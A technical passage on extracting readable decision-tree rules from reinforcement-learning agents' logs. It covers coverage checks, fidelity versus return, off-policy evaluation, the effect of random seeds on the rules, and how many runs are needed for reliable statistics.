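In the nine-record log from the section on CART, the rule "if ω is above 0.5, push right" is based on four records, with θ between 1 and 4 and ω between 3 and 9. The rule would also apply to a pole that leans left at θ = −4 but turns right at ω = 7. Both values are within the range of the whole log, but no record combines them. Checking the leaf's own range exposes the problem, because its lowest θ is 1.

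A leaf's range can still contain regions with no data, particularly when features are correlated. A stricter check puts the features on a common scale and measures the distance from the new state to the nearest row used for fitting. The investigator can set the limit at the 99th percentile of the same distance for rows in the test episodes. If a state is beyond the limit, the rule's answer should come with a warning that the log contains no evidence for it, though it may still be right.

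The share of test rows that trigger a warning shows how often the agent meets unfamiliar states. The rate could differ if the tree chose the actions, because its mistakes could lead to different states.

### When fidelity and return disagree

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found mismatches in Atari games between how often a model chose the same action as the agent and how well it scored. In Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression, which uses weighted sums of the features to give each action a probability, matched a PPO agent in 82.9% of states but scored noticeably worse than the agent. In RoadRunner, a decision tree matched a DQN agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly better than the agent.

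SILVER fits its surrogates to a small set of boundary states rather than to the whole log. It estimates how much each feature contributed to the agent's choices, groups the states accordingly, finds states on the boundaries between groups, and queries the agent for its action in each one. This gave only 36 boundary states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner, so the RoadRunner tree's low fidelity is not surprising. Its good score is harder to explain. RoadRunner has 18 actions, and some may have nearly the same effect in many situations, so the tree could choose a different action from the agent without lowering the score.

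ReShap, the successor to this method, fits its surrogates to all the states from 1,000 recorded episodes. This is closer to ordinary extraction from a log, although the features for the Atari games still come from the agent's own network. On LunarLander, where the features are physical quantities, the returns were as follows.

| Agent | Tree's return, as a share of the agent's | Logistic regression's return, as a share of the agent's |
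|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The full tree for the PPO agent did much better than the small LunarLander trees in earlier studies, but a full tree may be too large to read. For the DQN agent, the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression, agreeing with the agent in 78.0% of states compared with 73.0%, but its return was far lower.

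Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a replacement for the agent. For an explanation, however, the formula's return of 198.4% and the tree's 45.6% are both faults, because both are far from the agent's return. Ranking the two surrogates by return would hide the fact that neither explains this agent well.

When the aim is to explain recorded decisions, fidelity in the states the agent visited is the more relevant measure. Terra and colleagues make this point about retrospective analysis, where the explanation does not influence decisions. The tree's errors cannot compound because it never acts.

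Fidelity may also fail to reflect differences in style. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a tree with a TD3 agent that balances a pole smoothly. The tree reduced the agent's continuous forces to a few fixed levels, and when it controlled the system itself, it switched rapidly between pushing in opposite directions. An investigator can look for signs of this in a log by applying the tree to each row of a test episode and comparing how often its action changes with how often the agent's does. The tree might switch even more often when controlling the system, because each push could carry the system back across the same threshold.

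### Terra and colleagues' tests on stored data

Terra and colleagues scored their rules on stored data and then in simulation, which shows how far the stored data could have guided the choice of rules. Their method divides each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states, and keeps the combinations of levels that occur often, each of which becomes a condition for an action. If several actions share a condition, the method favours the one the agent chose most often under that condition.

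Some states match none of these conditions, so the rules use the nearest one. The share of such states is the study's measure of missing coverage. This measure would be useless for a CART tree, because its leaves cover every possible state.

When the researchers kept even the rarest combinations, every logged state matched a condition, but average fidelity fell to 63.1%. Keeping only enough of the most common combinations to cover 70% of each group gave a fidelity of 67.4% and left 3.7% of states unmatched.

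The researchers also compared two ways of dividing each feature, using either the median or thresholds from a small decision tree. The table gives averages over several settings. Returns are percentages of the largest absolute return in each task, so −100 in MountainCar means failure.

| Task and thresholds | States not covered | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, tree | 2.1% | 74.0% | 14.7 |
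| CartPole, median | 1.2% | 72.4% | 20.1 |
| LunarLander, tree | 6.8% | 49.0% | −35.3 |
| LunarLander, median | 27.6% | 33.8% | −35.1 |
| MountainCar, tree | 0.0% | 81.8% | −76.8 |
| MountainCar, median | 3.0% | 68.3% | −89.7 |

Higher fidelity was associated with a higher return in MountainCar, a slightly lower one in CartPole and no real change in LunarLander. The researchers attribute the poor results in CartPole and LunarLander to mistakes in a few critical states.

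In the antenna task, an operator could not have found the best replacement for the agent from fidelity alone. The rules with the highest fidelity, 80.2%, earned a reward of 10.10 per episode, while those with the lowest, 70.4%, earned 10.88. The agent earned 11.08. The differences are small, and the study compared only four sets of rules, so this is weak evidence that higher fidelity hurts performance.

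The fidelity scores may also be somewhat too high. Terra and colleagues used the same roughly 10,000 recorded steps to generate and score the rules, and one of their refinement methods adjusted the thresholds to improve the score on those steps. Held-out episodes would have been a stricter test.

### Estimating return from the log

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of one policy from data recorded under another. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For N episodes with returns Rₙ, the estimate is

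V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ

The weight wₙ is the product, over all steps of the episode, of

(probability that the tree takes the recorded action) / (probability that the agent takes it)

The log must therefore contain rewards and the agent's action probabilities, which a plain state-action log lacks. Suppose an agent pushes left with probability 0.8 in some state, and the tree always pushes left there. If the agent pushed left, the step multiplies the episode's weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. If it pushed right, the weight becomes zero and the whole episode is excluded. The larger weights of the remaining episodes compensate for the excluded ones.

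This compensation disappears when the agent is deterministic. Every factor is then one or zero, so an episode counts only if the tree agrees with the agent at every step. In the earlier example, with independent errors in 1% of states, only 13% of 200-step episodes qualify. If the errors cluster in a few episodes, more will qualify.

If a CartPole agent scores 200 in every episode, the formula estimates the tree's return at about 27, because it counts the 87% of episodes with a disagreement as zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar downward bias for systems that rank products or videos. A common variant of the formula, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, would estimate 200, because it averages only the episodes in which the tree matched the agent's every action. Neither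 estimate uses evidence about what happens after a disagreement.

The log does give rough bounds on the tree's expected return. The tree earns the same rewards as the agent until their first disagreement, about 86 points on average in this example. CartPole rewards are never negative and the maximum return is 200, so the tree's expected return must be between about 86 and 200, which is too wide a range to justify replacing the agent.

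In medical data, the usable evidence can shrink quickly. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, evaluated sepsis treatment policies that chose among 25 possible treatments every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments that a learned policy recommended. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167. That policy is the closest to an extracted tree, because it is a deterministic summary of the recorded decisions.

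The matching patients were also unusual. Those who matched the most-common-action policy stayed for an average of six four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Under one estimator, "never treat" ranked above every other policy because the patients who received neither of the two treatments were already less ill. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise always checking how many cases have nonzero weight.

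One can also learn a model that predicts the return of each action, which does not require the agent's action probabilities. But the model has to extrapolate to actions that the agent never took. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that such models can overestimate the return of unseen actions even when the data come from an optimal policy. In the sepsis study, a model-based estimate put the learned policy's value at about 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that no patients died.

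*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) compares ruling out actions missing from the log, predicting their rewards, and considering only policies that stay close to the data. It finds the last approach particularly effective. Under that approach, an extracted tree would be used only where it agrees with the agent or where the log contains the alternative action. If the agent is deterministic, this rules out most useful tests. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) explains that standard importance sampling cannot be applied directly when a deterministic policy chooses from a continuous range of actions, because the required ratio of probabilities does not exist.

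Anyone who can plan the log in advance should record rewards and action probabilities, and may be able to randomise some actions where it is safe. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to do this for recommendation systems. Long episodes make evaluation harder because few of them match the tree's choices throughout. If an agent took its preferred action 95% of the time and the tree always chose that action, only about one 200-step episode in 28,500 would match. Randomising a single step in each episode would leave far more usable data, and comparing the returns that followed would show how much one departure from the agent's usual choice lowers them.

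## How do random seeds change the extracted rules?

Running the same extraction code twice on the same task can produce different rules, because the code draws random numbers at every stage. Sometimes the two sets of rules describe the same behaviour in different ways. In other cases, the trees would choose different actions, or the agents they were extracted from behave differently.

### Where the seeds enter

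The training seed sets the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions, and the starting states of the training episodes. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as DQN, it also determines which stored steps go into each update. These effects build on one another, because one different exploratory action in the first episode leads to different states and therefore different weight updates, which change the actions in the next episode.

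After training, the logging seed affects a deterministic agent's episodes only through their starting states. CartPole's physics contains no randomness, so the agent always produces the same episode from the same four starting numbers.

The fitting seed determines which episodes the investigator uses for fitting, which rows remain if the investigator thins the log, and how CART breaks ties. With scikit-learn's default settings, growing the tree involves no other randomness. Two optional settings add randomness: one limits each split to a random subset of the features, and the other draws candidate splits at random. Both are mainly useful for ensembles of trees, so an investigator who wants one readable tree can leave them off.

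| Seed | What it affects | Can an investigator with only a log vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | initial weights, exploration, training episodes, order of updates | no |
| Logging | starting states, sampled actions, random events in the environment | only approximately, by resampling episodes |
| Fitting | data split, subsampling, ties | yes |

### One agent or a whole method

When an operator asks why a deployed controller acts as it does, the training seed is already fixed. Retraining with another seed would produce a different controller, whose rules would not explain the deployed one. The operator needs to know whether another log of the same controller, or another tree fitted to the same log, would have given the same rules.

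An investigator who has only one log and cannot record another can imitate a new recording by drawing whole episodes from the log at random, with replacement, until the new log has as many episodes as the original. This is a form of the *bootstrap*, which Breiman used to build many versions of a predictor and combine them. With 20 episodes, each resampled log omits about seven on average and repeats some of the others. A rule that is missing from many of the trees built from these logs probably depends on a few episodes. Resampling cannot show how the rules would change if a new log contained a kind of episode that the original lacks.

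For a claim about a method, such as the claim that CART finds simple rules for PPO agents on CartPole, the training seed is usually the main source of variation, because each seed can produce an agent that behaves differently. A hundred trees fitted to one agent describe only that agent, however many episodes the researcher records.

### When two rules tie

When two tests split a log equally well, the fitting seed can determine which one becomes the rule. This happens in the nine-record log from the section on CART if the ninth record is removed. In the remaining eight records, every pole that leans left is also turning left, and every pole that leans right is also turning right. The tests θ ≤ 0 and ω ≤ 0.5 both separate the four lefts from the four rights, so each has an impurity decrease of 0.5.

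scikit-learn's documentation confirms that the choice is then random, because the program shuffles the features at each split, even when it considers all of them. Lemaître (2018), in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, a reply on the software's mailing list, describes the mechanism: the program keeps the first tied feature it encounters, and the shuffling changes which one that is. The fitting seed therefore determines whether a reader sees "if the pole leans left, push left" or "if the pole turns left, push left".

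Both trees match all eight logged actions, so their fidelity is 100%. But they disagree at θ = 2, ω = −6, where the pole leans right and is swinging back to the left. The tree that tests θ pushes right, and the tree that tests ω pushes left. The eight records don't show which action the agent would take there.

The deleted record was of this kind. At θ = 1 and ω = −4, the agent pushed left, which broke the tie in favour of ω. If it had pushed right, the tie would have broken in favour of θ. A different logging seed could have produced the log with or without that record.

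Setting scikit-learn's `random_state` to a whole number makes the fit repeatable, but the choice between the two rules is still arbitrary. It also hides the tie, because every run gives the same answer. Refitting the tree to the same log with several seeds reveals the tie. If two features tie at the root (the first test in the tree) and each is chosen half the time, the chance that ten fits all use the same one is about 1 in 500.

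In a tree fitted to thousands of continuous measurements, exact ties are rare at the top but common near the bottom. Suppose ten rows reach a node and the agent took a different action in only one of them. One test can isolate that row on any feature where it has the lowest or highest value. If the features are unrelated to the action and to each other, each has a 20% chance of isolating the row this way, so the chance that at least two features tie is 18% with four features and 50% with eight. Requiring several rows in each leaf removes many of these ties because it prevents CART from isolating a single row.

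### Why a small change in the log can change the whole tree

Even without an exact tie, a slightly different log can produce a very different tree. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure *unstable* if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. He lists CART and neural networks as unstable, and nearest-neighbour prediction, which uses the most similar recorded cases, as stable. Extracting a tree from an agent therefore combines two unstable procedures, training a neural network and using CART to fit a tree to its behaviour.

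Breiman illustrates instability with linear regression, where the problem is easier to see. One way to simplify a regression is to keep only the variables with large coefficients and set the other coefficients to zero. In his simplest case, with a cutoff of 1, a coefficient of 1.01 stays unchanged but one of 0.99 becomes 0. A tiny change in the data can therefore add or remove a variable. Ridge regression, a stable alternative, shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor. If it halves them, 1.01 becomes 0.505 and 0.99 becomes 0.495.

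CART keeps only the best-scoring test at each node. Suppose a log has equal numbers of lefts and rights, and the two best candidates for the root are a test on ω and a test on θ. Each splits the log into equal halves with the same error rate on both sides, so CART picks the one with fewer errors. Over many episodes, the test on ω is wrong in 10.0% of rows and the test on θ in 10.4%, but the gap has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across episodes. In a log of 20 episodes, the average gap therefore has a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than twice the true gap of 0.4. About a third of such logs would put θ at the root even though ω is the better test. With 200 episodes, the share falls to about 8%.

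A different root also affects the rest of the tree, because it sends different rows to each side and the tests further down then separate different groups. CART's greedy search never revisits the root, and the two trees may have few rules in common by the third level. According to scikit-learn's documentation, small variations in the data might produce a completely different tree. Searching for the best possible tree instead of growing one greedily would reduce this variation, but the result can still switch between two trees that fit almost equally well.

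The fitting seed can also change the size of the tree, and therefore the number of rules as well as their content. Breiman ran three simulations in which a greedy procedure added variables to a regression one at a time. The prediction error rose and fell irregularly as the number of variables grew, which made the best number hard to identify. The curves for ridge regression were smooth. Choosing a tree depth by comparing results on held-out episodes poses a similar difficulty, because three levels of tests may do best on one seed's split of the episodes and five on another's.

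Breiman's remedy is to change the data slightly many times, refit the model each time and average the results. The scikit-learn documentation likewise recommends combining many trees. Averaging makes predictions more stable, but the investigator no longer gets the short list of rules they wanted from a single tree.

### Many trees can fit equally well

Instability is common when many different models fit the data about equally well. Breiman (2001) called this multiplicity of good models "Rashomon", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the multiplicity to information lost when data stand in for the real world. An agent's log likewise lacks information about the states the agent never visited. The two tied pole-balancing trees are a small example of this multiplicity.

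*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extended the idea to policies. Its definition is stricter than Breiman's because two policies must differ internally yet behave identically, not just score equally well.

The researchers simulated a taxi that has to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. The state has ten features, including the taxi's position, the passenger's location and destination, and the remaining fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy and listed its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks to reproduce those actions, changing only the random seed.

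The researchers compared the networks using *probabilistic model checking*, which computes every state a policy can reach and the exact probability of each transition. Watching the taxi for a few episodes could not prove that two networks behaved identically, because new passengers appear at random places. The 100 networks fell into ten groups with different behaviour. The 82 networks in the largest group were certain to complete all five jobs. The other 18 were not, although they had learned from the same complete list of correct actions.

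The researchers next ranked the ten features for each of the 82 networks by how strongly a small change in each feature affected the network's output. Many rankings differed, although the networks behaved identically. The paper prints the rankings for 21 of the networks. These all have the same four features in the top four places and differ mainly in the order. The flag for whether the episode had ended is first in all 21. That flag presumably never changes while the taxi is still working, so a high rank does not necessarily mean that a feature helps determine the taxi's actions.

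Gross and colleagues then gave more jobs to five of the identically behaving networks. The table shows the probability that each network completed all of its jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

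In the five-job task, all five networks would produce the same log from the same logging seed, so CART would fit the same tree to each network's log. This is reassuring for someone explaining the recorded behaviour, because the networks' internal differences do not affect the rules. But the networks behave differently with six jobs, so a single tree cannot correctly predict what all five would do. An investigator with only the five-job log could not tell which network had produced it.

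The experiment covers one small task, and its networks learned by imitation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training seed also changes the agent's experience, so perfect agreement between agents is probably less common. Gross and colleagues also cite a study of autonomous driving in which explanations for the same predictions differed clearly between models with similar accuracy.

### How much the training seed changes an agent

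In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the returns in each group. The two average learning curves differed so much that they appeared to come from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will produce larger gaps than others, so the result shows that seeds alone can create such a gap but not how often they do.

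Differences in score can also come from the logging seed. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms and ten seeds each, then recorded 100 games from every trained agent. In some cases all ten agents had similar spreads of scores, so someone who recorded only a few games from each could easily have mistaken variation within each agent for a difference between agents. In Space Invaders, by contrast, the scores formed two clusters only when the researchers combined scores from different agents.

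In the game Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with one algorithm fell into two clusters, and the average score, about 2,425, was one of the least common results. A short log may therefore contain only one kind of episode. If an agent plays unusually in 10% of its episodes, a log of 20 episodes has a 12% chance of containing none of them, and CART cannot find rules for behaviour missing from the log.

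The return may also stay the same while the actions change. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained agents on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. All the agents learned from the same records, so the seeds did not change their experience. Across random restarts, the recommended amounts of fluid varied little but the vasopressor doses varied considerably, even though the estimated values of the policies were similar.

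Lu and colleagues conclude that many different policies have similar estimated quality and that the agent cannot determine which is better. The policies may differ in actual quality, because estimates of return from recorded data can be badly wrong. The study also compares only how often each dose was recommended overall, which could understate the differences between policies. Two policies might both recommend vasopressors in 30% of cases but for entirely different patients. Some results held for every seed, including a large difference between the agents' recommendations and the doctors' decisions.

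Recommendations varied more between seeds when the reward depended on patients' long-term outcomes than when it depended on the immediate change in their prognosis. Agents given no information about earlier treatment were also highly sensitive to the seed.

Training seeds still matter in more recent extraction studies. In Stieger's MountainCar experiment, most agents failed his test of solving ten episodes in a row, but others trained with the same algorithms and different seeds passed. Conclusions about the extraction method therefore depend on whether they cover every trained agent or only those that learned the task.

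The ranking of extraction methods can stay the same even when the agents differ. CART outperformed rule lists on all 15 of Garrido-Merchán's CartPole agents, but the trees fitted to those agents may still have contained different rules.

Trees can copy one agent much better than another with a similar score, as with Stieger's PPO and DQN agents on CartPole. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard saved two versions of a trained DQN agent for each of three tasks, one after at least 1,000 more training episodes than the other. They fitted trees that predict each agent's Q-values with a linear formula in each leaf. Both CartPole agents scored a perfect 500, but trees fitted to one scored between 15 and 19, no better than random pushes, while trees fitted to the other scored between 54 and 75. In MountainCar, the two agents scored −146.5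 and −141.3, but trees fitted to the first failed to reach the flag, while trees fitted to the second scored about −154.

In both tasks, the better trees came from the agent that was more robust to random noise added to its Q-values, which was the longer-trained agent in MountainCar and the shorter-trained one in CartPole. Green and Sheppard varied the length of training instead of the seed, and they fitted their trees to new data collected in the simulator, so their results are only indirect evidence about seeds and recorded logs.

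### Measuring rule stability

No published study appears to measure how much the rules vary across seeds when trees are fitted to agents' logs. Stieger and Engelhardt et al. repeated their experiments with several seeds, but they averaged the returns and did not report how much the rules changed. Several simple measures could quantify this change.

**Agreement on common states** is the share of a fixed set of states in which two trees choose the same action. With more than two trees, the investigator can average this share over all pairs. If the trees come from different agents, the set should contain the same number of states from each agent's log, so that no agent's states dominate.

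For two trees fitted to the same agent, fidelity sets a minimum for how often they agree with each other. If one tree matches the agent in 92% of test states and the other in 90% of the same states, they can disagree only where at least one differs from the agent. This happens in at most 8% + 10% = 18% of the states, so the trees agree in at least 82%. No such minimum applies to trees fitted to different agents.

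When one action is very common, some agreement is due to chance. Suppose two trees each open a valve in 5% of states, but choose those states independently. They agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of states. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistical measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 96% then gives a kappa of only 0.58, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

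An investigator can refit the tree many times and count how often each feature appears at the root. If θ is there in six of ten trees and ω in four, the report should not present either as the agent's most important input. Repeating the count for the top two levels shows whether θ and ω swap places or one of them drops out of those levels.

**Threshold spread** is the range or standard deviation of the thresholds that different trees use for the same test. It is easier to interpret alongside the share of logged records that lie between the lowest and highest threshold. In the nine-record log, the possible thresholds for ω range from −2 to 3, but no records lie inside that range. A much narrower range could affect many records if they are concentrated there.

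Rules from oblique trees must be rescaled before they are compared, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number leaves a rule unchanged. For the two one-test CartPole rules quoted earlier from Engelhardt and colleagues, dividing each rule by its weight on ω gives the pole's angle a weight of 12.6 in one and 22.0 in the other. When the cart is stationary at the centre and ω is 0.5, the rules switch actions at leans of about 2.3 and 1.3 degrees, so they disagree only within that one-degree range.

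An investigator can measure the overlap between two rules with the same action by dividing the number of logged rows that both cover by the number that at least one covers. In the full nine-record log, θ ≤ 0 covers four rows and ω ≤ 0.5 covers the same four plus one more, so their overlap is 4/5, or 80%. The investigator could instead count the conditions the rules share, but this can give a completely different answer.

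The two trees that tied after the ninth record was deleted show how far the measures can diverge.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement in the eight logged states | 100% |
| Agreement in states drawn evenly from a box around the log | 50% |
| Same feature at the root | no |
| Overlap of the "push left" rules, by logged rows | 100% |
| Conditions in common | none |

### Different trees, same behaviour

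Trees that look different can still choose the same actions, because the order of the tests may not matter. Suppose an agent pushes right only when θ and ω are both positive. One tree can test θ first and another ω first, and they will choose the same action in every state. By root frequency, the two trees would disagree completely. A tree may also contain a test that leads to the same action on both sides, which adds a rule to the printed list without changing any decision.

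Other trees, such as those that rely on different but closely correlated sensors, agree only in states like those in the log. An investigator can look for this by comparing the trees in a wider range of states than the log covers. The log alone can't establish which tree matches the agent in the additional states, but the disagreements show where the rules depend on the seed.

Trees with nearly the same rules and actions can also have very different returns. In the earlier example, a tree with the near-fall rule and an otherwise identical tree without it would choose the same action in at least 99% of the logged states, but only the first could keep the pole from falling.

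## How many seeds are needed, and which tree should be reported?

The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. Explaining one deployed controller requires no other training seeds, but a claim about an extraction method requires many agents trained with different seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote, not an evaluation, which is fair when the claim is about a method.

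### Averages and recurring rules

Suppose a researcher trains n agents with different seeds, extracts one tree from each, and measures the trees' returns. The usual 95% interval for the average return is

x̄ ± t · s / √n

Here x̄ is the average of the n returns and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the error in estimating s from a few values. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.05 for thirty.

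A claim about a rule, such as "the tree tests angular velocity first", needs a different calculation. If the rule appears in a share p of all possible runs, the chance that it appears in all n runs of a study is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/n), the 95% lower bound on the rule's true frequency when it appears in every run of the study.

| Runs | Half-width of the interval for a mean, in standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 40 points | Lower bound for a rule found in every run |
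|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 99 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 50 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 29 | 74% |
| 15 | 0.55 | 22 | 82% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 15 | 90% |

Three runs provide very little evidence for either kind of claim. Narrowing the confidence interval for the mean to half a standard deviation on each side takes 18 runs. Showing that a rule appears in at least 95% of runs takes 59 runs, all of which must contain the rule. With ten runs, a single exception reduces the lower bound on the rule's frequency from 74% to 61%.

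In 2022, Engelhardt and colleagues fitted three-level CART trees to their PPO agent's CartPole episodes, and the trees scored a perfect 200 in all five repetitions. If those repetitions were independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a perfect score in a new repetition is at least 55%.

Runs are independent here if each one repeats everything the claim generalises over. For a claim about PPO agents, each run requires a newly trained agent, so ten trees fitted to one agent count as one run.

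The lower bound is also valid only if the researcher chose the rule before looking at the results. Suppose 20 candidate rules each have a true frequency of 70% and appear independently. The chance that at least one appears in all ten runs is 44%, and a researcher who noticed that rule afterwards would wrongly put its frequency above 74%. For multiple comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests remedies including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates and here lowers the bound to 55%. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as the same rule, such as one with the same feature and action and a threshold within some tolerance.

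Comparing two methods takes more runs than many studies use. If each method has its own agents, detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80% probability takes 17 agents per method, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 64. Applying both methods to the same agents usually takes fewer, because differences between agents then affect both methods.

### More trees or more agents

Training agents is expensive and fitting trees is cheap, so it is tempting to make up for a shortage of agents with extra trees. Suppose a researcher trains k agents, records m logs from each and fits r trees to each log. If the seeds at every stage are independent, the variance of the average score is

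σa²/k + σl²/(km) + σf²/(kmr)

The three variances measure differences between agents (σa²), between logs of the same agent (σl²), and between fits to the same log (σf²). Extra fits shrink only the σf² term, extra logs shrink the σl² and σf² terms, and extra agents shrink all three.

For example, let the standard deviations be 20 points between agents, 10 between logs and 5 between fits. Each design below produces 30 trees.

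| Agents | Logs per agent | Fits per log | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |

With three agents, even unlimited logs and fits could not bring the standard error below 11.5.

A researcher who treated the 30 trees in the first row as independent would typically calculate a standard error of about 3.5 instead of 12.9. The researcher can avoid this by averaging the trees for each agent first, then calculating the interval from the agents' averages. Garrido-Merchán likewise compares CART with rule lists by averaging the difference in return over six levels of detail for each agent before combining the 15 agents.

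For a single deployed agent, the first term disappears because nobody is generalising to other agents, which leaves a variance of σl²/m + σf²/(mr). With one log, extra fits can remove the σf² term but not the σl² term, so the investigator has to estimate the variation between logs by resampling episodes.

### When some runs fail

The t-interval works best when scores follow a bell curve, but returns often do not. Some agents learn a task and others fail, and some trees keep the pole up while others drop it immediately. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends bootstrap intervals for most comparisons. To calculate one, the researcher resamples the runs with replacement many times, averages each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The paper also notes that bootstrap methods generally need more data to give tight intervals,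 and advises checking whether the scores suit a t-interval.

A bootstrap interval from very few runs is too narrow, because an average of resampled scores can never lie outside the lowest and highest scores observed. If scores are spread symmetrically around the true average, three runs all fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, so a supposed 95% interval misses it at least that often.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to test how many were enough for reliable confidence intervals. For the average score on a single game, bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to their stated 95% coverage. About ten runs per game were enough for a summary of all 26 games, because the runs could be resampled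 within each game and the results pooled. Most extraction studies cover only a few tasks, so they gain less from pooling.

The researchers also recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. A few extreme runs barely affect it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. But it can hide failures that matter for extracted rules. Suppose eight CartPole trees score 30, 60, 480, 490, 495, 500, 500 and 500. Their mean is 382 and their interquartile mean is 491, although a quarter of the trees drop the pole almost immediately. The paper also recommends plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which makes such failures visible. With only eight runs, listing all the scores works just as well.

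### A 15-seed protocol

Garrido-Merchán (2026) follows much of this advice. He trained 15 agents per task in most experiments, reported interquartile means, and calculated intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples. He also tested paired differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and corrected the results for multiple comparisons. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate.

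The number of seeds limits what this test can detect. With n agents, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is the chance that one method wins for every agent when wins and losses are equally likely. With five agents this is 0.0625, so the result misses the usual 0.05 cutoff even if one method wins every time. Garrido-Merchán had only five LunarLander agents and relied on the size of the differences and their intervals. With 15 agents the minimum is 0.00006, far enough below 0.05 to allow for corrections.

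One of his results was statistically unclear with ten seeds but became clear with 15. It involved a stage that edits the extracted rules and keeps only the edits that raise the return. Among the 15 agents whose training he had cut short, editing improved the rules for ten and changed nothing for the other five. The test ignores ties, so the p-value was 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002, and 0.012 after correction for six tests. If a ten-agent study had found seven improvements and three ties, its corrected p-value would have been 0.094.

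Researchers should still fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until a difference becomes significant produces too many false differences. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure the size of a difference, and readers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of no effect. They prefer intervals, which Garrido-Merchán also reports.

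### The best of ten

Repeating a fit helps measure variation, but picking the best result introduces a bias. If ten scores come from the same normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the distribution's mean. Reporting the best score from ten equally good trees will therefore overstate how good the tree is.

In their 2023 study, Engelhardt and colleagues chose each oblique tree by taking the one with the highest return in the simulator out of ten. They did this because the trees varied greatly with the random seeds that set the initial oblique cuts. The paper does not describe running the chosen tree again on new episodes.

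Their earlier results suggest how large the bias could be. In 2022, the return of three-level oblique trees on MountainCar had a standard deviation of about 22 points across episodes, so an average over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 2.2. The best of ten equally good trees would then appear, on average, 3.4 points better than it was. If all ten had a true return of −113, the best would on average appear to pass the −110 threshold for solving the task.

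Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Running the winner on new episodes would show how much. This would have taken little time, since fitting and scoring ten oblique CartPole trees took about 18 seconds on a desktop processor.

Picking the best of several trees also makes a method look more consistent. If ten candidates are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the best score across repetitions is only 0.59 times that of a single tree's score. Someone who fits one oblique tree should therefore expect more variation than the 2023 results suggest.

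Selection can also distort comparisons between training methods. Agarwal and colleagues found that some studies had reported the highest score an agent reached during training, while others had reported its score at the end. The published comparison used the highest score for CURL and ranked it above an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

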